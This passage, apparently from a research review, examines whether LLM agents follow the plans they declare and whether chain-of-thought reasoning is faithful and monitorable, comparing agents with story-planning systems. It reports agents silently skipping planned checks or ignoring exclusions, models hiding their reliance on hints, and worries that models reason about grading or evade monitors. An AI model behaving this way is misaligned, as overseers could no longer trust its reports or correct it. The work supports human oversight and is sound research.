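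Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which marks a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria so that developers can comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with their agent's ordinary plan mode. They were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale), but scored no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. With so few people and questions, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it found no evidence that the extra confidence came from better understanding.

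Diagrams can help reveal faults in how steps connect. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record of an agent's finished work with a workflow diagram. In one task, the agent read a list of existing reviews but never used it to work out which reviews were new. The diagram showed the missing dependency, much as a story plan can show a missing causal link. A diagram is less likely to reveal a factual error within a step, such as when the agent treated a fictional place in a CV as a real European location.

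A plan that reads well is also weak evidence that the agent will succeed. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate agents' plans for household tasks in a text-based world. The correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task never exceeded 0.18. Most plans scored near the top of the scale. This would lower the correlation, but it also means the ratings were little help in predicting failure.

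### Do agents follow their plans?

Oota and colleagues also measured how often agents followed their plans. They tested three models on household tasks, two sets of web tasks and a set of software bugs. Each agent wrote a plan and received it as part of its input. A program then checked whether the agent completed every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the tasks.

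Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are approximate because it is often unclear whether an action completes a step. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35.

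Departing from a plan can be sensible. An agent that plans to look for an apple in the fridge and then in the cupboard should skip the cupboard if it finds the apple in the fridge. But the old plan stays on the record as if it still applied, which is a problem for an overseer. By contrast, when the Automated Story Director changed course, it switched to another explicit plan.

Liu and colleagues studied compliance on a larger scale, in 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan had four phases: explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They scored each run as

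(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the share that first occur in the planned sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls if the agent adds phases of its own. In one example, the agent explores the code, patches it and stops, skipping all its testing. Coverage and order are both 2/4 and fidelity is 1, so the agent still gets a middling score of about 0.63.

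The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added anything to the plan but often left phases out. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13% on average. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more bugs, which suggests that agents partly lose track of the plan as their input grows.

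When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, two of the models still went through most of the same phases, presumably because they had learned this routine in training. A run that matches its plan therefore doesn't show that the plan guided the run. To find out whether it did, an overseer has to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Agents can be much more reliable about their next action than about a whole plan. In the poker simulator used in Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two models departed from the decision they had just stated in only 0.7% and 1.4% of cases. The result depended on having the models put the decision in a labelled field. When a program tried to extract it from free text, it found apparent mismatches in 22–26% of cases, mostly because it had misread the text. Real mismatches can occur outside poker. In a preliminary study for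 *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the one the screenshot showed.

### Does the written reasoning explain the action?

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. An overseer might hope that it contains the reasons a plan omits. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for this to work. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must actually use it.

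Researchers often test the second condition by adding a hint to the prompt. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but its reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint, something outside the written reasoning changed the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews experiments from 2025 in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

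The results are more encouraging when a model needs its written reasoning to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in these cases, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one move in a grid world, inserted it before a different move, and made the agent act immediately. The action followed the inserted text, so written reasoning can control what an agent does.

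An agent's written reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful for oversight if it reveals misbehaviour often enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult problems.

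However, this may not last. Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that different training methods or larger systems could make reasoning harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. By contrast, improving a story planner doesn't make its causal links less informative, unless the designer drops them.

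### Does editing the plan change what happens?

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that shows its plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent begins. Its designers expected users to contribute knowledge the agent lacked, and to need to watch it less closely afterwards. The second benefit depends on the agent keeping to the plan. Felder and colleagues note that some of the 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* sometimes assumed the agent had done so, so that they could spend less effort reviewing its code.

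People make few changes to an agent's plan when they have the chance. *Cocoa* (2024) lets people edit the steps of a plan and divide them between themselves and the agent. In a lab study, participants accepted most of the proposed steps unchanged. They edited 28 steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. The plans may have been good, or the participants may not have checked them carefully.

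Editing can also make a plan worse. In He and colleagues' experiment, editing raised the average quality of the flawed currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 out of 5, and the success rate rose from 0% to 10–13%. But it lowered the quality of all three flawless plans. For the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not correct the actions. Correcting actions helped more with the trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, because the mistake appeared only once the agent started choosing an itinerary.

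Waypoint provides better evidence about experts. Felder and colleagues followed developers' requests from the review into the accepted plan, and then into the code that agents wrote from it without further help. Of 137 requests, questions and comments, 111 were reflected in the accepted plans and only two were wrongly left out, so developers could easily change the text of the plan. The researchers then checked the 51 requests that committed the agent to something identifiable in its work.

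| Planning tool | Commitments in accepted plans | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 33 | 31 | 2 |
| Ordinary plan mode | 18 | 11 | 7 |

Six of the seven failures in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. One developer had asked for a final check of the work against every requirement in the original request. The plan included this check, but the agent never did it. Even with a Waypoint plan, the agent didn't always do what the plan said. One plan explicitly ruled out a way of setting a list's sort order, and the agent used it anyway.

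Waypoint did better in the comparison, but the cause is unclear because its users made different requests and its agents had extra instructions to record evidence for each criterion. Reviewing and revising a Waypoint plan also took longer, averaging 18 minutes compared with eight.

Liu and colleagues tested correction more directly by changing the standard plan. When they told agents to patch the bug before reproducing it, one model still reproduced it first. When they removed the reproduction phase, two models still included it, though less often than when they had no plan at all. The changed plan had some effect, but it didn't fully override habits from training. Keeping the old order may have been good engineering, but a developer with a reason for the new order couldn't have relied on the agent to follow it. Reweighting the scoring formula in Anchorhead was a more dependable correction.

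### What did acceptable plans leave out?

One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that depended on a network connection that a company rule made impossible. The rule was in another team's wiki, and the agent had not taken it into account. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer who didn't know about such constraints would have found nothing wrong with the plan or the agent's execution of it.

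An agent's plan can also leave out how to handle things the agent meets along the way. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined agents that used websites with manipulative designs. In some cases, an agent's log showed that it had noticed the manipulation, but it didn't remove the item involved because that wasn't part of its task. People who supervised an agent avoided more of these designs than people working alone, but they tended to focus on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of the manipulation around it. A plan can therefore narrow a supervisor's attention to what it already covers.

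Tests have the same weakness. In Felder and colleagues' study, all 32 implementations made from accepted plans passed every test of the requested behaviour, as did 16 that agents made without a plan. But one of the 32 included only the server changes and omitted the planned web and mobile interfaces. The tests didn't cover those interfaces, so someone who looked only at the test results would have thought the feature was finished.

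Waypoint is designed to make omissions easier to see. Each plan lists what is out of scope, what the agent read and what it couldn't reach. Developers rated these plans as more complete and more likely to raise points they had missed. These ratings are only impressions, since nobody deliberately left a constraint out of a plan to see whether the developers would notice.

Researchers can also compare an agent's plan with one written by a person. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses a "missing rate", the share of the person's steps that the agent's plan lacks. This measure detects a missing step only if the person thought to include it. If neither plan mentions the rule in the other team's wiki, the missing rate won't count that omission.

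### Would formal plans work better?

The strongest argument for formal plans is that software can check them. If each action has explicit preconditions and effects, a program can find the first step that can't happen. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) counts how many actions in a plan a system could validly carry out. A formal goal would have exposed He and colleagues' faulty currency plan immediately, because the goal would list both exchanges and the plan could complete only one. If a program then carries out the plan, execution doesn't depend on a language model following it.

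Software can also enforce the order of a plan written in ordinary language. Oota and colleagues tried this on the household tasks. A program went through the steps one at a time, and a language model chose the actions within each step. The simplest version never revised its plan.

| Model | Success with the plan as text only | Success with a fixed plan that software enforced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48% | 56% |
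| Qwen3.6-35B | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 15% | 52% |

Oota and colleagues emphasise a larger gain, from 48% to 92% with DeepSeek. That version carried out several plans and picked the best result, so some of the improvement came from extra attempts. Enforcement guarantees the order of the steps but not that the agent will complete them. With the fixed plans, agents finished every step in only 54–73% of tasks before reaching the action limit.

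The main objection is that much of the work people want from agents has no suitable formal description. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that translating reasoning into symbols avoids unfaithful explanations in structured tasks but isn't feasible for open-ended reasoning. One of Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, for example, was to write a persuasive essay. A program could check that the essay exists and cites a source, but not that a reader would find it persuasive. A language model could write the missing formal definitions, but then the check would show only that the plan fits the model's own description of the task. The hybrid story managers that invented actions during play had the same limitation.

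A plan can combine formal and informal parts. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 acceptance criteria. Agents could check 161 by running a command or test, and the other 49 needed human judgement, for instance about visual layout. This suggests software could check a large part of ordinary programming work, though the agents wrote most of the criteria themselves and may have favoured ones that were easy to test. Formal rules seem most useful for limits that matter whatever the agent is doing, such as how much money it can spend or which files it can change.

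### Where the comparison with stories breaks down

Story systems were easier to oversee than today's agents in several ways, so methods that worked there may not carry over.

The story worlds were small and closed, so an author who suspected a missing precondition could check the whole list of possible actions. No comparable list exists for a coding agent, because it can write and run almost any program.

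Someone had also written the whole domain model, so an author could find a faulty rule and change it. A language model has no hand-written rules connecting its input to its next action, so a developer can correct the plan but can't directly inspect or change a habit that overrides it, such as reproducing a bug before patching it. This also makes authorial leverage harder to get, since an edit to an agent's plan usually affects one piece of work and may not have the intended effect even there.

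Story planners also had no reason to hide anything. Sabre models what characters believe about each other, but it doesn't model the author who will read its plan. A language model can reason about the people overseeing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the concern that models could become harder to monitor if they know someone is reading their reasoning, and notes that some designs do part of their reasoning outside text. None of the user studies described here tested plans that an agent had written to mislead the reader. Emmons and colleagues say their measure can't replace tests against deliberately evasive models.

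Finally, a bad story does little harm, whereas agents make payments and change software that people depend on. Higher stakes might lead people to check more carefully, and most of Felder and colleagues' participants said that Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes. But in He and colleagues' study, the three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and most participants still trusted the plans. The participants were using a simulation, so they might have been more careful with their own money.

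Agents also have some advantages. Their plans can be written in ordinary language, so someone who can't program can read one, ask what a step means and request a change. An agent can also show its plan to the person it will affect before it acts, whereas drama managers were supposed to go unnoticed by players.
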